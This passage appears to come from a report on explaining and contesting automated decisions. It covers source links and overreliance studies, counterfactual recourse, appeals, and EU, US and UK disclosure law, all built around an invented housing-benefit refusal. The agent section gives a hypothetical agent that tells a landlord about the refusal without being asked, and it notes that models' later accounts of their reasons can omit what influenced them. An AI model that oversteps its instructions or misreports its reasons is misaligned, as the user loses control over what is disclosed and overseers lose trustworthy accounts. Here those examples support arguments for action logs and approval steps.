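### Links to single claims and calculations

A more precise link should make checking easier than a link to a whole page. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested this with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, who edited AI-written texts about Mars exploration. Each person did one task with *PaperTrail*, the system that matches claims in an answer to claims and evidence in scientific papers, and the other with a simpler display that showed the source text when they clicked a highlighted sentence.

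Participants trusted the language model less after using *PaperTrail* (3.68 on a seven-point scale, against 4.22), but they didn't edit the text more. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the original wording survived, with 1 meaning no changes. The averages, 0.75 with *PaperTrail* and 0.73 with the simpler display, did not differ significantly.

This measure can't distinguish someone who checked every sentence and found nothing wrong from someone who read nothing, because both would score 1. The study also didn't measure whether the edits corrected errors. But participants' comments suggest that many did little checking. More than half mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task, and several complained that the system was slow. One wrote that they had depended on the AI more because time was short.

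Participants also rated *PaperTrail* lower for usability, with an average of 4.48 against 5.05. One participant found it cluttered on a small laptop screen, where the nested windows showed only a line or two of text. Breaking an answer into many claims makes each one easier to check but gives the reader more to get through.

Law and colleagues had more encouraging results when they linked a chatbot's figures to the steps that produced them. In each of two experiments, 90 people rated ten statements about visitors to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Some saw only the statements, some also saw computer code and its output, and some saw a panel with the steps of the calculation. All the statements were right in one experiment, and four were wrong in the other. One of the wrong statements was that the shop had over 2,000 times as many visits from the United States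 as from Colombia, when the calculated ratio was 1,844.

| Average rating in the experiment with errors | Statement only | Code | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the right ones, while people who saw the panel told them apart very clearly. But the panel was already open and marked every error in red, so the result shows that people believe correct warnings, not that they can find errors by following the steps themselves. A real checking system would miss some errors, and readers might then take the absence of red as proof that a figure is right.

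The results for code may be better evidence of how people check statements without help, because the code had no red marks. Many participants in that group had little or no programming experience, but the group's average rating of the wrong statements was still 1.6 points lower than that of people who saw only the statements. This may be because some of them noticed that a number in the output didn't match the text. Law and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how accurate the statements seemed to people, not whether people made better decisions.

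### Warnings without evidence

Telling people to be careful takes less work than building a source trail. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested such a warning and two other ways to reduce overreliance. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again. One group got plain advice. For the other groups, the advice came with a disclaimer about relying on it, had its uncertain parts highlighted, or implied the answer without stating it.

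These methods reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more good advice, so appropriate reliance generally didn't improve. Only the disclaimer improved it, on the logic questions but not on the jars. Implied answers made people better at sticking with their own correct answers, but took significantly longer to read. In some conditions, participants' confidence rose more when they had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice.

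The exception may be because people can check a logical argument against the question, but can't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. A reminder to verify an answer helps only if people have something to check it against. This is a guess, since the experiment had only two questions of each kind and no group that saw sources.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as a benefits office. They distinguish relying on an answer from skepticism, which is realising that it may need checking, and from verification, which is checking it. A person can doubt an answer and still use it, as the NASA researchers apparently did, or check it and miss the error, as many people did with Theta.

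All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. So when a study reports that sources reduced overreliance, readers often cannot tell whether people checked more, checked better or just became more suspicious. Few studies examine real organisations' chatbots, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with similar tasks.

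The review concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, because it directs them to the answers that most need checking. Blanchard and colleagues argue that sources help by making answers easier to verify, while an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

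### Where to put a source, how much to show and whether to name it

Putting evidence in the same window probably makes people check more, but none of these experiments compared showing a document in the window with linking to the same document outside it. Kim and colleagues also suggest highlighting the sources or putting them above the explanation, since people may stop reading once they have a satisfying account. Their own evidence for this is slight. When the answer was right, participants opened links in 28.2% of cases without an explanation and 25.0% with one. The difference was much larger in the fact-checking experiment.

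Precise links are most useful for the few claims that decide the answer. In the housing refusal, these are the income figure and the rule about one-off payments, so the caseworker's screen could show the relevant payslip lines with the rule underneath. Linking the woman's name and address too would add clutter without helping anyone find the error. But the system would have to choose the right claims, and if it had missed the back pay, it might leave that out, so the full payslip should stay one click away.

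Readers also want to know where evidence comes from. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources to avoid bias and told participants to consider the documents reasonably reliable, but some still found them hard to trust. They looked for clues in the format, the language and, most often, the use of statistics, which some took as a sign of a respectable source. Without source names, the woman might find a forum post full of percentages more convincing than a plain sentence from the housing regulations.

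People can also rely on a source's name instead of reading it, as when someone accepts an answer because it links to a government website. Showing the name, date and relevant passage together would let readers judge both the source and whether it supports the claim. Researchers could test the name's effect by changing only the name and keeping the passage the same, which none of these experiments did. For a claim about entitlement, the name is part of the evidence, because the office must follow a sentence in the current regulations but not the same sentence on a forum.

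## Turning an explanation into a correction, an override or an appeal

A claimant can check her payslip against the current regulations, see that the refusal is wrong, and still have no housing support, because the refusal stands until someone with the authority to change it does. If the notice doesn't tell her how to reach that person, she gains little from knowing why the office refused her claim.

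Research on explanations has often left out how people can use them to correct, override or appeal an output. Mansi and Riedl (2023), in *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, reviewed 11 surveys of explainable AI and listed what users could do with each kind of information. They found many ways an explanation might change what a user understands or believes, but only seven actions a user could take within the system, such as requesting more information, and six outside it, such as asking another person for help. At most two papers mentioned explanations that covered who was responsible for the model, which a person with a complaint needs to know. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) likewise notes that researchers had paid little attention to how people could use explanations to contest decisions in practice.

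Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked nine doctors and five computer science teachers what they would do with mock-ups of AI systems that recommended drug doses or course placements. The researchers linked 12 kinds of information to 60 different actions. Participants also wanted to know what would happen after they reported a problem. One doctor expected a reply to a medical question within about 20 minutes, and a teacher said they would lose faith in a system that took a semester to fix an error. Another teacher, on reading that the system was 95% accurate, asked how many of the other 5% would know how to correct the mistake, which a better accuracy figure wouldn't show. The mock-ups didn't respond to participants, so these answers describe what they imagined they would do.

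### Matching the action to the reason

The right action depends on what the reason reveals.

| What the reason reveals | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An input is wrong | Correct the record and rerun the decision | The income figure includes back pay |
| A source is weak or doesn't support the claim | Search again for a better source | A chatbot relies on a forum post about back pay |
| The system misapplied a rule | Override the decision or ask for human review | The office used the income limit for one person for a household of two |
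| The system lacked an important fact | Submit the fact for human review | A student accused of cheating has dated drafts of the essay |
| The decision is sound, but a fact behind it can change | Recourse | A loan applicant pays off a debt and applies again |
| An agent did something the user didn't want | Undo the action or repair the damage | An agent cancelled the wrong appointment |

A caseworker can override a refusal immediately, but a claimant can only ask for a review. A form for correcting personal data won't help the claimant if her data are right but the office used the wrong limit.

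The back pay could belong in either of two rows. The figure of 1,620 euros is a wrong input for regular income, but it was entered because the system did not apply the rule about one-off payments. Correcting the figure fixes this woman's claim, while fixing how the system reads payslips also helps the next claimant with back pay.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, ask what evidence should make an institution, by its own standards, reverse a decision. They argue that common explanation methods don't provide it. Suppose LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour near one case, indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That seems backwards, so the model is probably wrong about some applicant like her, but her own refusal may still be right.

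Wrong data are better evidence if correcting them would change the decision, and so is a fact the system never considered, like the student's drafts. Huang and Grote give a medical example in which a model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. He has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. He can show why the model is probably wrong about him, even if it is accurate in general, but only because he knows how diet, iron and his illness are related.

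Freiesleben and colleagues also count disagreement among equally good models as evidence. Developers who train a model several times on the same data, changing only arbitrary settings, can get models that perform equally well overall but disagree about a particular person. Say a bank trains 100 of them, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong about her, depending on which decision her information justifies, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This is a good reason for a person to look at the application, though it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong.

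Some systems let users correct the model as well as an individual output. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) describe a system that explains each prediction and lets the user explain any correction back to it. An email program of this kind might show that it filed a message under "work" because of the word "meeting", and the user could tell it to give that word less weight. Participants who used the prototype understood the system 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as those who used a traditional learning system. This approach suits a program that learns one person's preferences, but it is poorly suited to a benefits office, where one claimant's changes to the model could affect decisions about everyone else.

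### The housing claim from refusal to approval

Here is how the woman's claim could proceed if the office had a route for each step. The dates are invented, like the rest of the case.

1. On 10 April, the office sends a notice of the refusal. It gives her household income as 1,620 euros and the limit as 1,500 euros of regular income a month. It also tells her where to appeal within 14 days.
2. She disputes one record, the income figure.
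3. She follows the link from the figure to her March payslip and points to the line with 200 euros of back pay.
4. A caseworker records the 200 euros as a one-off payment and changes her regular income to 1,420 euros. The old figure stays in the file.
5. The office reruns the claim with the new figure, and the system approves it.
6. A second caseworker checks the payslip against the rule on one-off payments and confirms the approval.
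7. The office sends her the new decision with a record of what changed.

If she had been told only "claim refused, 87% confident", the process would have stopped at the second step. She could still have appealed, but only by saying that she disagreed, because she wouldn't have known which record to dispute. A reviewer would then have had to search the whole file, knowing that most refusals with this score are right.

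Huang and Grote recommend much the same process for a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. The bank should ask her to confirm her record, and it should then correct any error and run the application again. They say this guarantees that any error will be found, which seems too optimistic. If the benefits office asked the woman whether her March income was 1,620 euros, she might well say yes, because that is the total on her payslip. She needs to see the rule about one-off payments next to the question.

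If the office reruns the claim with the same payslip, the system will probably read 1,620 euros again, so the caseworker's correction has to override the automatic reading. The office should also use the same versions of the model and the rules as before. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the correction or the new software changed the result. If the system still refuses the claim at 1,420 euros, income wasn't the only reason, and the office has to find the other one.

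The sixth step matters because the system has already misread this payslip once, and an approval can be wrong too. The final record might look like this:

| | First decision | New decision |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip total | 1,620 euros | 1,620 euros |
| One-off payment | Not recorded | 200 euros |
| Regular income | 1,620 euros | 1,420 euros |
| Limit for two people | 1,500 euros | 1,500 euros |
| Result | Refused | Approved |

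The record should also include who made the correction, when, and on what evidence. The office can then look for other people with the same problem. In an earlier example, it had refused 100 people with one-off payments, 40 of them wrongly. Searching the refused claims for payslips with back pay or bonuses could find the other 39 wrongly refused people, who may never have appealed.

### Finding the nearest input with a different result

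When a person accepts a decision and wants a different one next time, the usual tool is a counterfactual explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and is told, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

Their method searches for an alternative input x′ that is close to the person's real input x but has a different result. Let f(x′) be the model's score for the alternative and y′ the score the person wants. The software looks for the x′ that minimises

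λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an alternative that misses the desired score, and the second penalises distance from the person's real situation. The software raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the score is close enough to the target. It measures distance by adding up the changes to all the features:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how much that feature typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people differ a lot on that feature. Using this distance also tends to produce alternatives that change only a few features, which makes the advice easier to read.

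Suppose a lender calculates an applicant's score as income minus twice the debts, both in thousands of euros, and approves anyone with a score of at least 20. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 10 has a score of 10. She could reach 20 by raising her income to 40 or by cutting her debts to 5. If the median absolute deviation is 10 for income and 2 for debts, the distances are

higher income: 10 / 10 = 1

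lower debts: 5 / 2 = 2.5

The higher income is closer, and no mixture of the two changes is closer still. So the lender tells her, "If your income were 40,000 euros, you would get this loan." But if debts varied as much as income among the lender's customers, lower debts would be the closer option, at 5 / 10 = 0.5, and she would get different advice about the same refusal. Which change is "nearest" depends on the distance measure, which doesn't account for how hard it is for her to earn more or pay off a debt.

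The method doesn't require revealing the model's inner workings, so it puts little burden on the institution and the result is easy to understand, though it may not be useful.

### Problems with following the advice

The change needed to get a different result may be impossible. Wachter and colleagues tested their method of finding such changes on a small model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a simple distance measure, the method produced one alternative with a grade average of −1.6. A better measure removed such values, but to get an average prediction, one black student would still have needed to be white and to have scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

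Designers can restrict the search to things people can change, and they should when the goal is recourse. But Huang and Grote point out that this removes features such as race, sex and age, which are often the ones that matter for contesting a decision. The student can't act on the advice to be white, but could use it as evidence that the prediction depended on race. The same explanation therefore can't be expected to serve both recourse and a challenge to the decision.

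Checking for discrimination also takes more than one counterfactual. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject a woman if only her race or only her sex were different, but would accept her if both were. With ten yes-or-no characteristics that shouldn't affect the decision, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

A change may also improve the score without improving what the score is meant to predict. Freiesleben and colleagues describe successful recourse as changing both, so that the applicant gets the loan and then repays it. If she moves her debts into a relative's name, she may pass the lender's formula without becoming more likely to repay. The formula also holds everything else constant, whereas a higher income would probably increase her savings too. Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignored such causal links. They argued that accurate causal models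 are very hard to build, and that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors without such models.

Advice can also go out of date. Suppose the loan applicant takes two years to raise her income to 40,000 euros, and by then the lender has updated its model and requires a score of 25. Her score has reached 20, as the lender advised, but the lender refuses her again. The lender could put an end date on its advice and honour it until then, but it would have to accept some applicants whom the new model rates as too risky.

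The most serious problem is that recourse may lead people to obey a rule they should contest. Freiesleben and colleagues mention a lender that rejects a credit applicant for living in a neighbourhood where many people default. The counterfactual advice would be to move, but it would be better to ask why the address counts at all.

Huang and Grote discuss the real case of Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who couldn't get low-skill service jobs because of his results on personality tests. An applicant told "You would have got an interview with a better test result" could seek recourse by practising the test. Behm's case instead led to a discrimination lawsuit. The counterfactual alone would not have been enough to win it, because he also had to connect the result to his illness and show that the illness didn't affect his work. Reports from earlier jobs supported the second point, but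 another applicant with the same test result might not have had such reports.

Several counterfactuals can be true of one decision, so an institution can choose which to disclose. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, an applicant, Kenji, would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. An employer that disclosed only the first would be telling the truth while hiding the grounds for a complaint.

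Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to test changes they choose themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "what-if" access. The woman with the back pay could enter 1,420 euros and see whether the system would approve her claim. Both proposals limit the number of queries, partly because unlimited queries might let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. The limit means people have to know what to ask. Huang and Grote suggest giving them a case worker, who might have told Behm to ask about the personality test. They acknowledge that this costs money, and that people who are already well off may be best able to use the answers to game the system.

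### Who appeals and who doesn't

Research on contestable AI deals mostly with the process around the explanation. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) summarises a framework by Alfrink and colleagues that lists five features for systems and six practices for their developers. The features include a way to request human review and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. When the paper came out, nobody had validated the framework, and it lacked examples practitioners could readily apply.

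*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses 65 submissions to a consultation on Australia's AI ethics framework. The contributors disagreed about what contestability is, but agreed that it should protect individuals. They also thought that contesting an algorithm's decision required the same processes as contesting a human's. This is a sensible minimum for the benefits office, which presumably already had an appeals procedure when it adopted its AI system. However, a person can answer questions about a bad decision they made, but the office can reconstruct the AI's decision only if it has kept the inputs and the software version.

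People may have a right to appeal and still be unable to use it. *Understanding contestability on the margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) studied public services in India and the United States and found significant barriers to contesting decisions. Lawyers and workers from non-governmental organisations often accompany people through the process. The researchers suggest that public services should themselves do more to prevent wrong refusals and make people aware of their legal defences. For the housing claim, the office could check every payslip for one-off payments before refusing anyone.

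In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) held 21 interviews about the information and procedures people would need to contest the decisions of a system that detects illegal holiday rentals. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting a system that detects welfare fraud. Designing for counsellors makes sense because someone who has seen many refusals may recognise a mistake that recurs across claimants.

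Interviews and design studies can uncover barriers, but they can't measure how often people appeal or win. Even official appeal figures need careful reading. As an invented example, suppose the office makes 1,000 refusals, of which 130 are wrong, and reviewers always reach the right decision. Only some people appeal:

| | Wrong refusals | Right refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 130 | 870 |
| People who appeal | 26 | 26 |
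| Refusals overturned | 26 | 0 |
| Refusals that stand | 104 | 870 |

Of the office's refusals, 13% are wrong, and four out of five people who were wrongly refused never get their money. Half of the appeals succeed, which might suggest that half of all refusals are wrong. The office could also make the system look much better than it is by announcing that it had to overturn only 2.6% of its refusals. A low appeal rate may mean that the decisions are good, that the notices are unclear or that people have given up. To find out, the office would have to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

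If better explanations led more of the wrongly refused people to appeal, the number of overturned decisions would rise even though the system hadn't got worse. An office that treats every overturned decision as a failure therefore has a reason to keep its explanations vague.

### When an agent has already acted

An AI agent that acts on a user's behalf may send a message, make a payment or delete a file before the user sees any explanation. The user then needs to know what the agent did, whether it had an instruction to do it, what information it relied on, and how to reverse it. Suppose the woman had asked an agent to help with her appeal. A useful record might look like this:

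| Action | Instruction | Information used | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved a draft appeal with an income of 1,620 euros | "Prepare my appeal" | Total on the March payslip | Edit or delete the draft |
| Moved her appointment at the office to Thursday | "I can't come on Tuesday" | Her calendar and the office's booking page | Move it back, if the Tuesday slot is still free |
| Withdrew her first appeal in order to file a new one | "Correct the income in my appeal" | The office's page on appeals | File again by 24 April, but not after that |
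| Emailed her landlord that the office had refused her claim | "Ask whether I can pay the rent a week late" | The refusal notice | Impossible, although she can send a follow-up |

The first and last rows contain different kinds of mistakes. The agent was told to prepare the appeal but used the wrong income figure, and she can fix this by correcting the figure. The email was accurate, but she had asked the agent only to request more time to pay, not to tell her landlord about the refusal. To prevent that from happening again, she has to limit what the agent may disclose.

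Linking actions to the information behind them also helps when one wrong fact has spread. If the agent copied the 1,620 euros into the draft appeal, a budget and a message to a debt adviser, she can search the record for every action that used the figure. Undoing only the latest action would leave the other errors in place. The software that carries out the actions should write the record as they happen, because a model's later account of its reasons may leave out what influenced it.

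The third row shows that an action may be reversible only for a limited time. An undo button that worked on 20 April would not work on 25 April, so the record has to include the deadline, and the agent should warn her before it passes. Other actions can be made reversible for a while. If the email program had held each message for ten minutes, she would have had a chance to stop the one to her landlord.

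An agent must explain an irreversible action before taking it. It could show the user the exact email, the recipient and the instruction behind it, then wait for approval. Asking about every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and the user would soon start approving requests without reading them. It makes more sense to let the agent edit drafts freely and ask before it sends, pays or withdraws anything. Google PAIR similarly recommends that designers increase automation in small steps and automate more when users' trust is high or the risk of error is low. The risk of error is the safer guide, because an agent that a user trusts completely may still withdraw the wrong appeal.

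## What the law requires people to be told about automated decisions

The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all have rules on what an organisation must reveal about an automated decision. The rules come from different fields (data protection, AI regulation, consumer credit and medical devices) and set different standards for what counts as a sufficient reason.

### When a score is already a decision

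Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as it might for housing support, that law must include suitable safeguards. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

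In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the word "solely" might let both companies avoid the rules, because the agency could say that it only calculated a number and the bank could say that its own staff made the decision.

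Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that this conclusion depended on a factual finding by the German court that referred the case: a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. According to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, without the ruling the agency would not have had to explain its score, because it had made no decision, and the bank generally couldn't have explained it, because it didn't have the information.

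The ruling leaves open whether refusals count as automated when a caseworker confirms nearly everything his own office's system recommends. Its reasoning suggests that they do, and European data protection authorities already say in their guidelines that a decision with only token human involvement still falls under Article 22. But a decision probably falls outside Article 22 if the caseworker opens the payslip and makes up his own mind.

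Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council approved its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), the Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted a position. The existing Article 22 applies until they agree on a new law.

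### Why a formula is not an explanation

The most detailed ruling on what counts as an explanation came from a dispute over a phone contract for 10 euros a month. A mobile operator in Austria refused the contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had calculated her score, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

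An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the information was true.

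In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how, even when the process is complex. A company can't meet this duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

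The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. They tied the standard to its purpose of letting people give their views on a decision and contest it. A score alone fails that standard, and so does "equal weighting", because CK could not have used it to argue that anything was wrong.

The invented lender in the last section subtracts twice an applicant's debts from her income, a formula she could check in seconds. Sending it to her with her own figures and the pass mark would probably satisfy the ruling. A real credit model may combine hundreds of factors, and a customer who received all of them would be no better able to find an error than before.

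The words "actually applied" appear to require a faithful explanation, including when AI writes it, so a convincing explanation based on the customer's debts would not be enough if her address had determined the score. A lender that asks a language model to write the reasons afterwards therefore takes a legal risk, because such models often leave out what influenced them.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

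The GDPR offers little to someone when a decision about them involved both an AI system and a person who used their own judgment. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers that situation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of" output from certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These are the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. They include systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness and job applications.

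Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The claimant could learn what the system recommended and what the caseworker did with that recommendation. A confidence score would not show either. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a fully automated refusal would normally fall under the GDPR instead.

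It is less clear when anyone can use this right. The Sozialministerium (2025), Austria's social affairs ministry, told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, which are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment that sets the new dates does not mention it, so on paper it has applied since August 2026.

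In practice, a claimant would have trouble relying on Article 86 now. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An office could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply. The claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted to delay the article.

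A second obstacle, which is harder to get around, is that the amended Act exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start, unless the design changes significantly after that. This covers every high-risk system in use today. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private lender could keep an unchanged system outside the Act for longer. Unless a court reads the exemption narrowly, Article 86 will have very little effect before December 2027.

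### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have long required a lender that refuses a credit application to either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The duty also covers other unfavourable actions, such as closing an account, and it applies whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

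The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Regulation B explicitly prohibits a lender from merely citing its internal standards or saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender can find the principal reasons behind a score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It can then report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The invented example below uses a pass mark of 85.

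| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 34 | 36 |
| Debts | 10 | 22 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Income | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 53 | 85 | 97 |

She lost 14 points on payment history and 12 on debts compared with people who just passed, but 16 on payment history and 20 on debts compared with all applicants. Both methods are acceptable, so whether payment history or debts is the main reason for the refusal depends partly on which comparison the lender chose. A careful lender would report both factors. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

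Machine learning made it harder to give accurate reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) responded with two circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), addressed credit decisions made with complex algorithms. Under it, a lender could not lawfully use a model for these decisions if the model was too opaque for the lender to state the specific reasons for them.

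The second circular, which the CFPB (2024) first released in September 2023, dealt with the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms. Lenders could not tick the nearest item if it didn't accurately describe why they had refused credit. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague. Rohit Chopra, the bureau's director at the time, said AI was expanding both the data behind lending decisions and the list of possible reasons for refusal, the trade publication DS News reported.

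CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the bureau decided not to enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, and *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), from the law firm Venable, noted that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits would continue. Lenders lost the bureau's explanation of how the old rule applies to new models. A lender could now argue that a checklist item that loosely matches its actual reason is specific enough, though it would have to persuade a court.

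Regulation B doesn't give the applicant a right to have a person reconsider her application. She can use the reasons she is given to correct an error, or to improve her finances and apply again. She can also sue if she suspects discrimination or didn't receive proper notice.

### Medical software that a clinician can check

American medical law has a very different kind of rule, which lets developers avoid device regulation partly by showing the basis for their software's recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many medical programs as devices, but under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat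 a patient.

Under FDA guidance from 2022, developers should supply the information a doctor needs to review the software's output. This includes the software's purpose and intended patients, the medical information it needs as input, a plain-language account of its logic and of the data and studies behind it, and relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unusual data. A program that cited a treatment guideline and the patient's test results would come much closer to meeting the guidance than one that displayed only "sepsis risk 87%", which would give a doctor nothing to review.

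The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. It said it no longer intended to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. The clinician still has to be able to review the basis for the recommendation.

The condition applies to a limited set of programs. Software that analyses medical images remains a device however well it explains its results. A program that fails the condition can still be legal, because its developer can take it through the FDA's process for devices, where the evidence generally concerns safety and performance. The law therefore allows both approaches in the debate over reliable but opaque medical AI, since a developer can either let the doctor check the reasoning or have the regulator check the product.

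The doctor can reject a recommendation after reviewing it, but the rule gives the patient no right to see the reasons or appeal. The legal test is whether the doctor is able to review the basis for a recommendation, so a developer can meet it even if few doctors do.

### The United Kingdom after the Data (Use and Access) Act

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, let organisations make significant automated decisions on a wider range of legal grounds, but keep strict limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

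The safeguards apply to a significant decision with no "meaningful human involvement". The organisation must give the person information about the decision and enable them to respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, the organisation must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Clicking "confirm" without opening the file would probably not count as meaningful involvement by a caseworker.

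The Act doesn't specify what "information" about a decision must contain. An organisation might argue that "claim refused by an automated system" is enough, and a claimant could reply that nobody can contest a decision knowing only that. She has a stronger argument under the separate right of access, which still covers meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts can consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but aren't bound by it. The government can add to the safeguards by regulation, so the details may become clearer.

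### The rules side by side

| | What triggers the duty | Who is owed the reason | Required content | Is a score or generic statement enough? | What the person can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | A significant decision made solely by automated means | The person affected, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | No | Give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the decision, or use the safeguards in the law that authorised it |
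| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | The person affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Complain to a supervisory authority or use rights under other laws |
| US: Regulation B | A refusal of credit or other adverse action | The applicant | The specific principal reasons | No | Correct errors, reapply, complain or sue |
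| US: medical software | A developer wants to stay outside the device rules | The health professional | The basis for the recommendation | No | Reject the recommendation |
| UK: 2025 Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The person affected | Information about the decision | Unclear | Respond, obtain human intervention and contest |

The British rules leave the most room for argument over the line "claim refused, 87% confident". None of the laws in the table helps someone who asks a chatbot whether back pay counts as income, because the answer isn't a decision about them. The laws also don't specify whether the stated reasons must come with links to the underlying documents.

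### Trade secrets

Companies that sell scores often object that explaining them would let competitors copy the model and applicants learn to game it. Dun & Bradstreet argued that, because of trade secrets, it did not have to tell CK more than it already had. Austrian law supported such objections by generally denying access that would compromise a business secret.

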